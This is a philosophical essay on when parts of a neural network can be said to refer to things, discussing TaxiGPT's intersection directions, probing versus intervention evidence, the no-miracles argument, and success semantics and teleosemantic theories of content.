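# Contrastive explanation and the attribution of reference to neural network components

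## What it means to say that part of a network refers to something

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a trained network to work out how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers in the field regularly report that some part of a network represents something, such as an edge in a photograph, a square on a game board, or the location of a city. Philosophers of mind have long argued over the same kind of claim about brains, asking what makes a state inside a head be about a dog and not about something else. One tempting answer for networks is that a part is about a thing because its being about that thing explains why the network does its job well.

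For example, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas claim in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) that a network they call TaxiGPT "represents intersections and streets". TaxiGPT is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Vafa and colleagues first trained networks of this sort on routes through Manhattan in 2024. Each route is a string of symbols giving an origin, a destination and the turns so far. The network is trained to predict the next turn from these strings, with no map in the training data.

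The evidence for the claim comes from the network's activations, the numerical values its units take on a given input. One can treat the activations at one layer (1,600 numbers in TaxiGPT) as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern across the units that can be present more or less strongly. For each intersection $v$, Beckmann and colleagues averaged the activations over moments when the taxi stood at $v$ and subtracted the overall average to get a direction $u_v$. For 99.6% of the intersections they observed, they could tell where the taxi was at least 90% of the time by checking which intersection's average was nearest to the current activations.

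They then tried to change the taxi's location as represented in the network's activations. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the same goal but required different moves to reach it. With the taxi at X, they changed the activations $h$ at layer 11 to $h + 1.5u_T - 1.5u_X$. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network then produced the move that would have been right from T. It never did so without the edit, and it did so 8% of the time when the edit used the directions of randomly chosen intersections.

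Even if all of this is correct, we can still ask what makes $u_T$ refer to the intersection T rather than merely correlate with it.

### Vehicles, contents and the word "feature"

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend the philosophical distinction between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the state or part inside the system that does the representing, and the content is the condition outside the system that the vehicle represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle, and the content is that the streets run a certain way. The content determines when the vehicle is correct. For example, a state with the content "the taxi is at T" is correct when the taxi is at T and wrong otherwise. Reference is the narrower relation between a vehicle and the particular object, property or kind that it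 is about. The state in the taxi example refers to T even when it is wrong.

A vehicle is a component of the network, meaning any part that one can pick out and alter. Most components need not be vehicles, and a vehicle need not be a single neuron. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) takes up the philosopher Nicholas Shea's suggestion that vehicles in networks are something like sets of points in the space of activations. TaxiGPT supports this suggestion. It has 4,516 intersection directions but only 1,600 dimensions at each layer, so it could not give every intersection its own unit. The directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

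Interpretability researchers mostly use "feature" where a philosopher would say either "vehicle" or "content". *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an essay on the distinction, collects examples from a 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues. In that paper, "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of something inside the network, but neurons also recognise "dog related features", which are presumably features of the dog. Definitions also differ between papers. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a subspace of the activation space and treats whether it means anything as a further empirical question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects the presence or expression of that concept. The claim "this feature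 represents intersection T" could therefore turn out false under the first definition, whereas under the second, calling something a feature already implies a good part of the claim. Because the word is ambiguous in these ways, it is best avoided in arguments about reference.

### Why correlation is not enough

The weakest relation that might pass for representation is carrying information. A state $r$ carries information about a condition $x$ when the two are statistically dependent, so that learning $r$ changes the probability of $x$ ($p(x \mid r) \neq p(x)$). Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that this condition is easy to meet. For example, heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves about past sunlight.

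The standard tool for finding information in a network is the probe, a small classifier or regression model that researchers train to predict a property from the network's activations. If the probe does well on examples it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about the property in a form that a simple model can extract. Probes take little compute to run, and for years researchers treated a probe's success as a sign that the network represented the property.

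*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) shows how weak a sign this is. It revisits a 2024 result by Gurnee and Tegmark, who trained probes on the language model Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places and the death years of historical figures. They took the result as evidence of something more coherent than surface statistics. Barenholtz ran the same probes on static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers, one list per word, compiled from which words tend to occur near which others. No network processes the name. The vectors explained 50 to 59% of the variance in coordinates and 42 to 57% of the variance in year of death. Llama-2-7B did better, at 87% and 78%, but equally static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries reached 79% and 80% on the entries they covered.

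This happens because places in one country share a language, institutions and neighbours, so their names appear in similar contexts. The names of eastern places, for instance, lie closer to words in British spelling such as "organising". Keeping the probe as a test of representation would mean accepting that the word vectors represent longitude too, and calling something a representation would then tell us almost nothing. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding cannot show that language models have a map of the world, not that they lack one, and he leaves causal experiments outside his comparison. Similarly, a linear readout of TaxiGPT's intersection directions recovers latitude and longitude almost perfectly (98.8% of the variance), but Beckmann and colleagues state that they have not shown that the network uses this layout.

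Information-based accounts of reference have a deeper problem, which more accurate probes would not solve. Anything that refers must be able to get things wrong, but statistical dependence does not allow for error. Baker and colleagues imagine someone wearing prism glasses that flip the visual image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, so it is natural to say that the visual system misrepresents the object's position. Yet the wearer's visual states carry exactly as much information about that position as anyone else's. Similarly, some people see faces in electrical outlets. If outlets and faces cause the same brain response, the response carries information about the condition "face or outlet". A theory based only on information then implies that the response represents this condition and is never mistaken.

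An internal state correlates with objects in the world, with intermediate causes such as the pattern of light those objects reflect, with background conditions, and with whatever triggers the state in error. Correlation alone therefore does not determine which of these the state represents. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, following Jerry Fodor's 1987 discussion, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to machine learning.

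TaxiGPT's mistakes fit the pattern well. Beckmann and colleagues ran it on rides whose goal was much farther from the starting point than in training (a median of 32 moves away, against 9), and on 8.5% of them it made a move that the street map does not allow. In about a quarter of the illegal moves, the most active direction was the one for a wrong intersection, which had few legal moves in common with the true one. Subtracting the wrong intersection's contribution removed a little over half of the probability that the network had assigned to illegal moves. The obvious description is that the network misrepresented the taxi's location. But the direction for T also correlates well with the condition "at T, or at X late in a ride with the goal still far off". If that is its content, the network represented the location correctly and then selected a bad move for some other reason. Ruling out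 this reading requires something other than correlation.

### Finding out what a network uses

The usual next step is to ask what the network does with the state. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three criteria for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activations carry information about the property, the network uses that information, and misrepresentation is possible. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a test that any theory of content must pass, not as something that fixes content. This seems right. We can reject a theory that cannot make sense of the wrong turns in Manhattan, but the possibility of error does not determine which intersection a given direction is about.

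Two techniques provide most of the evidence about use. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and the researcher checks what the network can no longer do. Patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. If the output shifts towards what the other input would have produced, the component was carrying the difference between the two inputs. The edit that moved the taxi from X to T is similar to patching.

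*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports using both techniques to study spatial reasoning in language models. Ablating the most important spatial components lowered accuracy by 29% on orientation tasks and by 14.5% on tasks of following spatial instructions, while ablating non-spatial ones had a negligible effect. Patching in activations from a different spatial situation shifted the answers towards that situation, most strongly in layers 14 to 18 and hardly at all in the final layers. Unlike probes, interventions like these test whether the network itself uses the information. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because anything such an experiment finds is relevant to the task by construction.

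A direction can be good for detecting something but poor for steering. In TaxiGPT, Beckmann and colleagues also derived intersection directions from a trained probe. These detected intersections almost as well as the averaged directions, with 98.1% accuracy against 99.7%. They were much worse for steering, moving the taxi successfully at most 59% of the time.

The same approach partly answers Barenholtz about cities. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes pushing a model's activations along the directions that a probe had found for latitude and longitude. Pushing away from a city's true position made the model's answers about which country the city is in markedly worse, and pushing towards it made them slightly better. So the directions do affect the model's answers. But a direction that encoded only the country,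 and no coordinates, should produce the same damage on a question about countries.

Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusal of harmful requests to illustrate what each kind of evidence permits. If activations at a layer predict refusal, one may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there. If changing the activations changes the rate of refusal, one may say that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism. If amplifying a unit makes a system talk about cats, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* likewise treats this as only "some evidence" that the unit represents cats.

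### Success as the test, and what has to be selected

A more promising proposal is that a component refers to something if its referring to that thing explains the network's success. The standard of success has to be stated, since low error in training, accuracy on new data and getting a real taxi to its destination are different achievements. Suppose the standard is making legal moves, which the random-walk version of TaxiGPT did 99% of the time. On this proposal, it does so well because certain directions refer to the intersections of Manhattan and the network picks its moves accordingly. This reasoning resembles the no-miracles argument in the philosophy of science, according to which a theory's success would be miraculous if its terms referred to nothing. The proposal also allows for error, because if the direction for T refers only to T, then its becoming active at X is a mistake, and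 that mistake explains the illegal turn.

Many things besides reference explain a network's success. Transformers rescale their activations at every layer by a common factor, and removing that step would very likely wreck TaxiGPT's predictions at least as thoroughly as removing its intersection directions, yet nobody thinks the scaling factor refers to a street. Facts outside the network also explain its success. Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, one trained on random walks and the other on slightly noisy shortest routes. The random-walk network reached its goal on 63.1% of rides with forced detours, and the other on 0.2%. The randomness of the training routes is therefore a large part of why TaxiGPT succeeds, but no direction in TaxiGPT is about that randomness. Its success also depends on the streets having stayed where they were and on the electricity supply.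 Inferring reference from success therefore requires a principled way of setting these background conditions aside.

The proposal also requires selecting both a content and a vehicle, and it is easy to mistake selecting one for selecting both. Williams and colleagues separate the corresponding research questions of what contents a model represents and which of its parts are the vehicles.

In TaxiGPT, the candidates for the vehicle include the averaged direction at layer 11, where steering works best, the direction at layer 18, where reading works best, and the whole subspace of a few hundred dimensions that contains most of the variation among the intersection directions. The network also uses the intersection directions active at several earlier positions in the ride, so the vehicle may extend over those too. Barez and colleagues warn that a structure that steers behaviour may be only one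 of several that encode the same concept. More elaborate interventions can rule out some candidates. These include causal abstraction tests of whether changes to a network match changes to a simpler algorithm.

Selecting the referent of $u_T$ means choosing among conditions in the world, so the candidates are of a different sort. $u_T$ might refer to the street corner or to the set of legal moves there. The legal-moves reading has some support, since intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, and in the training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, the directions encoded legal moves before they reliably distinguished one intersection from another. For the finished network, this reading seems too coarse, since there are only 104 sets of legal moves for 4,516 intersections, and the activations distinguish nearly all the intersections. The corresponding node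 in the street graph that generated the training routes is harder to rule out, because corner and node match one to one on every ride, and editing the activations, however precisely, changes neither Manhattan nor the graph.

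## The argument from a network's success to the reference of its parts

The inference from TaxiGPT's legal moves to the reference of its intersection directions has a well-known precedent. Physicists believe in electrons although nobody has seen one, largely because theories that mention electrons predict so much so well. Scientific realists think this is a good reason, and hold that our best theories are approximately true and that the unobservable things these theories mention exist. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle", and philosophers call this defence of realism the no-miracles argument.

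Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out the no-miracles argument in steps. Scientific theories accurately predict phenomena that their inventors did not use in building them. If the theories were very far from the truth, these predictions would be right only by an enormous coincidence. We should prefer a straightforward explanation of the success to a coincidence. So our best theories are approximately true, and the entities they posit are real.

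The argument therefore has two conclusions. The first concerns truth. Satellite navigation depends on calculations from relativity, so its success is a reason to think relativity is approximately true. The second concerns reference. When physicists use the word "electron", they are talking about something that exists. Either conclusion can hold without the other. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier calculated the position of an unseen planet that was disturbing Uranus's orbit. Following the Titius–Bode law, he assumed that the planet was about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus. He was still referring to Neptune, even though it is only about one and a half times as far.

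### Putting a network in the place of a theory

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this argument to networks because they think the usual tests of representation leave it unclear whether activations correspond to anything in the world. They argue that a trained network plays the role of a theory, since it is a compact product of past data that predicts new data. Networks are also extraordinarily successful, both at narrow tasks such as classifying images and playing Go and at general tasks such as modelling language and writing code. They argue that this success would be miraculous if the networks' representations and computations did not at least roughly correspond to entities and laws in the training data, and thus in the natural world. They draw both of the traditional conclusions, that the network's representations correspond to entities in the world and that the theory implicit in the network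 is a useful guide to the structure of its task.

Before we apply the argument to a theory, we know which terms' reference is in question, such as "electron", but nobody has a list of a network's terms. Theories also consist of sentences, which can be true, whereas networks contain none. This second difference matters less, because a map contains few sentences and can still be accurate.

A match with the training data is also not enough to establish a match with the natural world. TaxiGPT learned from strings that a program had generated from a street graph, so its success is evidence of a match with that graph. To conclude that it matches the streets of Manhattan, we also need to know that the graph matches them. Or suppose that a language model predicts the next word as well in stories set in Middle-earth as in guidebooks to New York. Its internal states correspond to regularities in the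 text in both cases, even though Middle-earth doesn't exist.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then use the argument a second time, to support researchers' explanations of a network. They call the idealised account of how a network's learned internal structures produce its behaviour the "ur-explanation". Researchers cannot check their own explanations against it directly. But if an explanation accurately predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations, they argue that it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were wrong about how the network works. Their example is Neel Nanda and colleagues' 2023 account of a small network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They grant that other explanations are less accurate layer by layer, and that substituting these for part of a network's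 computation noticeably changes its performance. They also grant that the statistical tests researchers run in practice may be much too weak to establish a match.

This second argument supports a different kind of reference from the first. If it works, the phrase "the direction for T" in a researcher's paper refers to a real structure inside TaxiGPT. It does not follow that this structure refers to an intersection, because an explanation of TaxiGPT would predict the same activations if we replaced "street corner" with "node in the street graph" throughout. The argument also assumes that the activations represent something.

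### Successful theories about things that do not exist

The best-known objection to the original argument comes from the history of science. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed successful theories whose central terms referred to nothing. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light, for example, described waves in an all-pervading medium called the ether. Siméon Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, a round disc's shadow should have a bright spot in the middle. He meant this to refute the theory, but François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Similarly, Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected Newton's figure for the speed of sound using the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. There is no ether and no caloric, so success does not guarantee that a theory's central terms refer.

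Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos replied in the 1990s that a theory's success supports only the parts of the theory that helped produce that success. Kitcher distinguished a theory's working posits, which its users need to derive their predictions, from its idle ones. Deriving Poisson's spot requires light to behave like a wave, with crests and troughs that add up or cancel out, but not any particular view of what the ether is made of. Laplace's correction requires air to heat up when a sound wave compresses it, which is true whatever heat is.

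P. Kyle Stanford has objected that it is too easy to call a posit idle in hindsight. Realists know which posits later scientists abandoned, and may be calling those idle for that reason. Networks have an advantage over historical theories here, because we can remove a component and see whether the success disappears, without waiting for later research to show which components were idle.

But the reply is less effective for networks than for theories. Anything that might count as a working posit of a theory is already a candidate for reference, because the theory describes it, whereas most working parts of a network are not candidates. TaxiGPT almost certainly needs its rescaling step, for example, but that step refers to nothing. So the requirement that a component contribute to the network's success can rule out idle components, but we cannot use it to determine which of the others refer.

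Psillos also argued that "ether" referred to what physicists now call the electromagnetic field, because the field carries light, as the ether was supposed to. A rule this generous would save the inference from success to reference by making reference very easy to achieve. Applied to networks, it would let a component refer to whatever in the world was responsible for the success it contributes to, and we could no longer say that the component had got something wrong.

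### Networks are trained to succeed

Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1980 that we can explain the success of science without mentioning truth. Scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the ones still in use are successful. This explanation fits networks even better than theories, because training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and developers abandon the runs that go badly.

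Jarrett Leplin answered in 1997 that selection explains why a group contains only successful members but not why any particular member is successful. The qualifying rules at Wimbledon explain why the finalists are all excellent players, but to explain why one of them is excellent, we have to talk about her serve and footwork. Similarly, training explains how TaxiGPT came to have weights that work, but not why those weights work, because a network that had the same weights by accident would drive just as well.

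Leplin's answer shows that there is something left to explain, but reference is not the only possible explanation. A network can memorise training examples with randomly assigned labels, and so score perfectly on its training data even though the labels contain no pattern for it to represent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore rest their argument on generalisation, meaning success on data outside the training set. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026) defend their own no-miracles argument for AI in *Explaining AI’s successes*, and they too assume that success on the training set is not enough.

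*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) argues that moving to new data does not rescue the argument, and poses a dilemma for Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel. If success must be the kind of novel prediction that impresses scientific realists, networks do not satisfy the argument's premises. If success on inputs unlike the training data is enough, the outputs resemble accommodation, the fitting of a theory to results already known. Accommodation is no miracle, so realism is not needed to explain it.

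The force of this argument seems to depend on how new the test data are to the network. TaxiGPT, which was trained on random walks, coped with forced detours far better than the network trained on near-shortest routes. Random walks reach many odd positions, so detours were probably less unfamiliar to TaxiGPT than to the other network, and fitting past data may explain more of its success than it first appears. The better the training data cover a test, the less of a network's success is left for the reference of its parts to explain.

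### How probable was reference to begin with?

Colin Howson objected that the no-miracles argument commits the base-rate fallacy. Let $R$ be the claim that a network's internal states refer to the things its task is about, and $S$ the claim that the network succeeds. The argument relies on $S$ being likely if $R$ is true and unlikely if $R$ is false. It does not follow that $R$ is likely given $S$, because the probability of $R$ given $S$ also depends on how likely $R$ was before we saw the success.

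Suppose that a network succeeds with probability 0.9 if its states refer and 0.1 if they do not, and that only 5% of networks have states that refer. Of 1,000 networks, 50 have such states, and 45 of those succeed. Of the other 950, 95 succeed. So only 45 of the 140 successful networks have states that refer. In symbols,

$$P(R \mid S) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 0.32.$$

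The network's success makes it more than six times as probable as before that its states refer, but it is still more likely than not that they don't. A realist could avoid this conclusion by starting with a higher prior probability, but an opponent has no reason to accept that prior.

Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann reply that we can get evidence about the prior from how often theories in a field succeed. Let $f$ be the proportion that succeed and $p$ the prior probability of $R$. With the same two probabilities as before, $f = 0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, so $p = (f - 0.1)/0.8$. A prior of 0.05 means we should expect only 14% to succeed. If we find that 30% do, the prior should be 0.25, and the probability of reference given success rises to 0.75. The argument can therefore work without a high success rate. *The probabilistic no miracles argument* (Sprenger 2015) similarly finds that the argument's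 force depends on the discipline and on how stable its theories are.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi refer readers to Dawid and Hartmann's version, but they do not estimate a success rate for networks. It is hard to see what the right rate would be, since it depends on whether we count abandoned training runs. Suppose we count only finished networks and find that 95% of them succeed. No prior is compatible with this if the probabilities of success are 0.9 and 0.1, so we have to revise at least one of them. Here are two revisions that both fit a success rate of 95%:

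| Chance of success with reference | Chance of success without reference | Implied prior for reference | Probability of reference given success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

In the second row, learning that a network succeeds hardly changes the probability that its states refer. We cannot determine which row is right from the success rate. We need to know how often networks would succeed without reference, and the two sides disagree about that.

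There is no consensus on how well neural networks would perform without representing the entities their predictions concern. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes criteria for when a network contains a model of the world, and explicitly does not assume that a network with perfect accuracy must contain one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how a network may map observations directly to predictions without representing any theory of the underlying entities. It also describes protein language models that acquire representations of structure and function from sequences alone. Such examples show that networks can develop these representations without being given them, but not how well the networks would perform if they lacked them.

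### Explaining success without mentioning reference

Even if the probabilities favoured reference, reference might not explain the network's success. Deflationists about truth hold that calling the sentence "snow is white" true only says that snow is white. On their view, the word "true" is useful for generalising, as in "everything she told me is true", but does not pick out a property that makes things happen. One can take the same view of reference.

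In Paul Horwich's example, Bill wants a beer and nods because he believes that nodding will get him one. Nodding does get him a beer, so he gets one. The explanation seems complete, and it does not mention truth. We can explain a legal move by TaxiGPT in the same way. The direction $u_T$ was active, its activity made a left turn likely, and the taxi was at T, where a left turn is legal. A deflationist will say that "the directions refer to intersections" only sums up thousands of explanations like this one.

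Gamester (2017), in *Truth*, argues that such explanations leave something out. He imagines a game show in which the host puts a cheque for a million pounds in one of two boxes. Alison thinks it is in box X, chooses X and wins. Callum thinks the same and also chooses X, but somebody has secretly moved the cheque to Y. A billionaire in the audience, who happens to love box X, is so pleased with his choice that she gives him a million pounds. The deflationist can explain both successes by saying that each contestant thought choosing X would bring them a million pounds, and it did. Yet only Callum's success was a coincidence. Gamester thinks an adequate explanation has to distinguish the two successes, and that the obvious way to do so is to say that Alison's belief about the cheque was true.

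The same thing could happen in TaxiGPT. Suppose that the taxi is at X, the direction for T is active, and the network chooses a move that is right for T and happens to be legal at X too. The deflationist's explanation has the same form as when the taxi is at T. If we say instead that the direction refers to T and is active by mistake, we can see that the network was lucky and predict that the same mistake will produce illegal moves at intersections where T's moves are not allowed.

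Kitcher makes a related point about patterns of success. In his example, Ophelia has a map of Elsinore and regularly finds her way to the brook, the chapel and the graveyard. Explaining each trip separately does not explain why she *tends* to arrive. Kitcher thinks that causal relations between the elements of her map and the places they refer to explain this tendency. Wrenn, in *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, agrees that a list of explanations for single trips may miss the pattern, but denies that these causal relations help explain it. He argues against the view that a mental state refers to a place because of how that state came about. If Ophelia's map put everything in the wrong place, its elements could still have the right causal history to refer to the brook and the chapel, but she would get lost. And if lightning destroyed her memory of the map and a freak accident replaced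 it with an exact duplicate, she would find her way as well as before, although the duplicate would lack that history. Wrenn attributes her success to the effect of her present mental states on her movements, together with the layout of the town.

Anyone who answers van Fraassen as Leplin did faces a difficulty if reference depends on how a network's present state came about. On that answer, the present state explains the network's success whatever its origin, so reference would not explain the success. Wrenn's objection does not apply to theories on which a state refers to something partly because of its role in successful behaviour, and he sets those theories aside.

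A network's success, then, most plausibly supports the conclusion that its states systematically match the things its task involves. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel draw a conclusion little stronger than this. They argue that successful AI systems contain "quasi-representations", which would count as representations if they were also about something. Their example is GraphCast, a weather forecasting system. They point out that this argument is more plausible than their earlier version because its conclusion is weaker, and that even anti-realists can accept it. But since the argument no longer concludes that a network's states are about anything, it no longer gives us a reason to think that anything in the network refers.

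### From the whole network to a component

Even if all of these objections fail and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument is sound, it shows that TaxiGPT contains representations that correspond to Manhattan's intersections, but not which of its components they are, because the premises describe the success of the whole network. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* raises a similar problem about opacity: it is hard to separate a model's quasi-representation of its target from whatever else the model has captured.

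Kitcher and Psillos could examine Fresnel's derivation line by line to see where each assumption entered. The premise that TaxiGPT nearly always makes legal moves gives us nothing comparable to examine. It equally supports attributing reference to the averaged direction at layer 11, the direction at layer 18 and the subspace that contains them all, and would also support attributing it to a component nobody has examined yet.

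## Theories on which content is what explains success

According to the no-miracles argument, a network's success is a reason to think that its states refer. The argument leaves open what reference is, but some philosophers define reference in terms of success. On their theories, a state's content is roughly whatever must be the case for behaviour based on that state to succeed. If one of these theories is correct, we can find out what TaxiGPT's direction $u_T$ refers to by working out when the moves it causes are good.

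### Success semantics

Frank Ramsey proposed a simple theory of this kind in 1927, and J. T. Whyte defended one in 1990 under the name "success semantics". On this view, a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees the success of the actions it causes, and an action succeeds if it satisfies the desires behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates David Papineau's version with someone who wants food and looks in the fridge. Looking there will get her food if there is food in the fridge, so the belief that makes her look there is that there is food in the fridge.

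But people rarely act on one belief at a time. She also has a belief about where the fridge is, and the formula gives only the condition under which all the beliefs behind her action are true together. Papineau solves this by comparing sets of beliefs that share a member. If she goes to the same place to put the milk away, her belief about where the fridge is contributes to both trips, but her belief about the food contributes to only one.

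The theory also needs an account of desires. For Papineau, a desire's content is the effect for which natural selection or learning favoured it. TaxiGPT presumably has no desires, so we have to choose a standard of success for it, and our choice affects what $u_T$ refers to. Suppose a move succeeds if it is legal. If $u_T$ makes a left turn likely, the move will succeed wherever the taxi can turn left. There are many such places, so $u_T$ would not refer to T in particular.

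Now suppose that a move succeeds if it takes the taxi closer to its destination. $u_T$ and whatever in the network registers the destination will then together cause different moves for different destinations. T is probably the only intersection where all of these moves would succeed, so comparing destinations singles out T, much as comparing trips to the fridge singles out what each belief is about.

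Even someone whose beliefs are all true is not strictly guaranteed to succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that she still depends on gravity, oxygen and other conditions that she may have no beliefs about.

### Teleosemantics

In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Papineau developed theories that appeal to past success instead. Philosophers call this approach teleosemantics because it bases content on biological functions. A trait's functions are usually the effects for which natural selection favoured it. In Millikan's theory, a producer sends a signal to a consumer, which acts on it. The signal's content is the condition that explains why consumers that acted on it succeeded in the past.

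Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, explains the theory using honeybees. A bee that has found nectar dances when it returns to the hive, and the direction and distance that other bees then fly depend on the dance. For example, two seconds of vertical waggling might send them 400 metres towards the sun. In the past, flying to that spot after such a dance helped colonies survive and reproduce because there was nectar there. So the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, even when the dancer is wrong.

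Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives a general formula. If a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve some end $E$ responds to a state $R$ with behaviour $B$, then $R$ represents $C$, the condition that ensures that $B$ leads to $E$. Vervet monkeys, for instance, look up when they hear one of their alarm calls. Looking up helps them survive if there is an eagle about, so the call means "eagle". It would still mean "eagle" if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls, because looking up at those doesn't help a monkey survive.

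This gives us a way to answer the disjunction problem by explaining why $u_T$ represents "at T" and not "at T, or at X late in a long ride". The rest of the network responds to $u_T$ with moves that suit T. In training, those moves reduced the network's error when the taxi was at T and tended to increase it when the taxi was at X. Only the cases at T help explain why the network came to respond this way, so $u_T$ refers to T and misrepresents the taxi's location when it is active at X.

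Teleosemantics also allows for lucky successes. Papineau imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream, not knowing that it has dried up, and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but the belief has not performed its function, which was to direct the monkey to water in the stream. When $u_T$ is active by mistake at X and the move happens to be legal there, TaxiGPT's success is lucky in the same way.

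### Training in the place of natural selection

Teleosemantic theories can treat a network's training as playing the role that natural selection played for bees. TaxiGPT has the directions it has because they helped it predict turns during training. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever drew on Millikan's approach in their 2021 book *Making AI Intelligible*, and Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including teleosemantic ones.

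Teleosemanticists have generally wanted their theories to cover learning as well as evolution. In Shea's version, learning doesn't have to resemble natural selection, so it doesn't matter that training adjusts a single network while natural selection chooses among many variants. It is enough that producing an output in the past contributed, through feedback, to the system's present tendency to produce it. Shea applies his theory to a trained neural network.

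Training also gives us a standard of success we did not have to choose. But that standard is predicting turns in strings, so the condition that explains TaxiGPT's past success could be the taxi's position in the street graph rather than in Manhattan. Whether a network trained only on text can refer to anything beyond the text is a further question.

Basing content on history has a drawback, which Wrenn's duplicate map already illustrated. If an accident produced an exact, untrained copy of TaxiGPT, none of its directions would refer to anything, although it would drive just as well. Shea discusses a well-known case in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create a perfect duplicate of a person. He argues that at first none of the duplicate's behaviour clearly counts as success, so there is nothing for contents to explain, but that its states start to acquire contents once it begins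 to learn and to keep itself alive.

This reply is less convincing for networks. We could check the accidental TaxiGPT's moves against a street map and find that nearly all were legal, which looks like a success that needs explaining. And if nobody trained it further, its states would never acquire contents. Shea could answer that legality is our standard and has played no part in making the accidental network what it is. But then wanting to know why a network makes legal moves is not, by itself, a reason to attribute contents to it.

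### Who or what uses an activation?

To apply Millikan's or Papineau's theory, we also have to identify the consumer of $u_T$. A driver who follows TaxiGPT's directions uses its output, but never comes across $u_T$. Papineau allows consumers to be mechanisms inside the same individual, and these can produce further representations instead of behaviour. In vision, for example, one mechanism detects edges, and another uses its results to construct representations of whole objects. The first mechanism's states represent edges because the second treats them in ways appropriate to edges. By the same reasoning, the consumer of $u_T$ at layer 11 is the part of the network after layer 11. The steering experiment is good evidence that this consumer treats $u_T$ in ways appropriate to T.

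However, the later layers may not form a single consumer. In a transformer, each layer adds its results to a running total available to all later layers, so many components can read $u_T$. Some may use it to rule out illegal moves, and others to work out where the taxi will be next. If content depends on the consumer, $u_T$ might represent a set of legal moves for the first group and an intersection for the second. Animals sometimes use one signal in two ways like this. Shea cites a chicken's call that warns other chickens of a predator and also lets the predator know that the chicken has seen it.

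Shea raises this difficulty for brains, where signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between areas, and it is hard to pick out consumers in a principled way. He also doubts that we can always treat one layer as the consumer of the layer before it. If a layer's output is itself a representation, we may have to know what it represents before we can say when the layer has succeeded, and then we would be explaining one content by another.

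### Shea's theory: correlations that explain success

Shea therefore does without consumers and begins with what the whole system achieves, which he calls its task functions. For an output to be a task function, the system must first produce it robustly, meaning in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external circumstances. Second, the system's tendency to produce it must be explained by a history of natural selection, learning from feedback or the output's contribution to an organism's survival. (Deliberate design also counts, but Shea sets it aside because it depends on the contents of the designer's mind.) Making legal moves seems to be a task function of TaxiGPT, which makes them after many different sequences of turns and learned to do so from feedback.

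A component $R$ represents a condition $C$ if $R$ carries what Shea calls unmediated explanatory information about $C$. This means the correlation between $R$ and $C$ plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions, and does so through an algorithm that $R$ and the other components carry out.

Shea illustrates this with an imaginary robot that moves along a line until it reaches a power source. A register $r$ correlates with the robot's position. The robot subtracts $r$ from a fixed number, and the result, which correlates with its distance from the power source, controls the speed of its wheels. Suppose the light gets brighter along the line, so that $r$ also correlates with brightness. We could use brightness to explain how the robot reaches the power source, but we would have to add that brightness varies with position. The correlation with brightness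 therefore plays only a mediated role. The correlation with position explains the robot's success without that addition, so $r$ represents position.

Shea also suggests a practical test, which is to ask which of a component's correlations would make the most difference to the system's success if it became slightly more or less reliable while everything else stayed the same. For the robot, it is the correlation between $r$ and position. The result is only evidence of what a component represents, and the test does not always give an answer.

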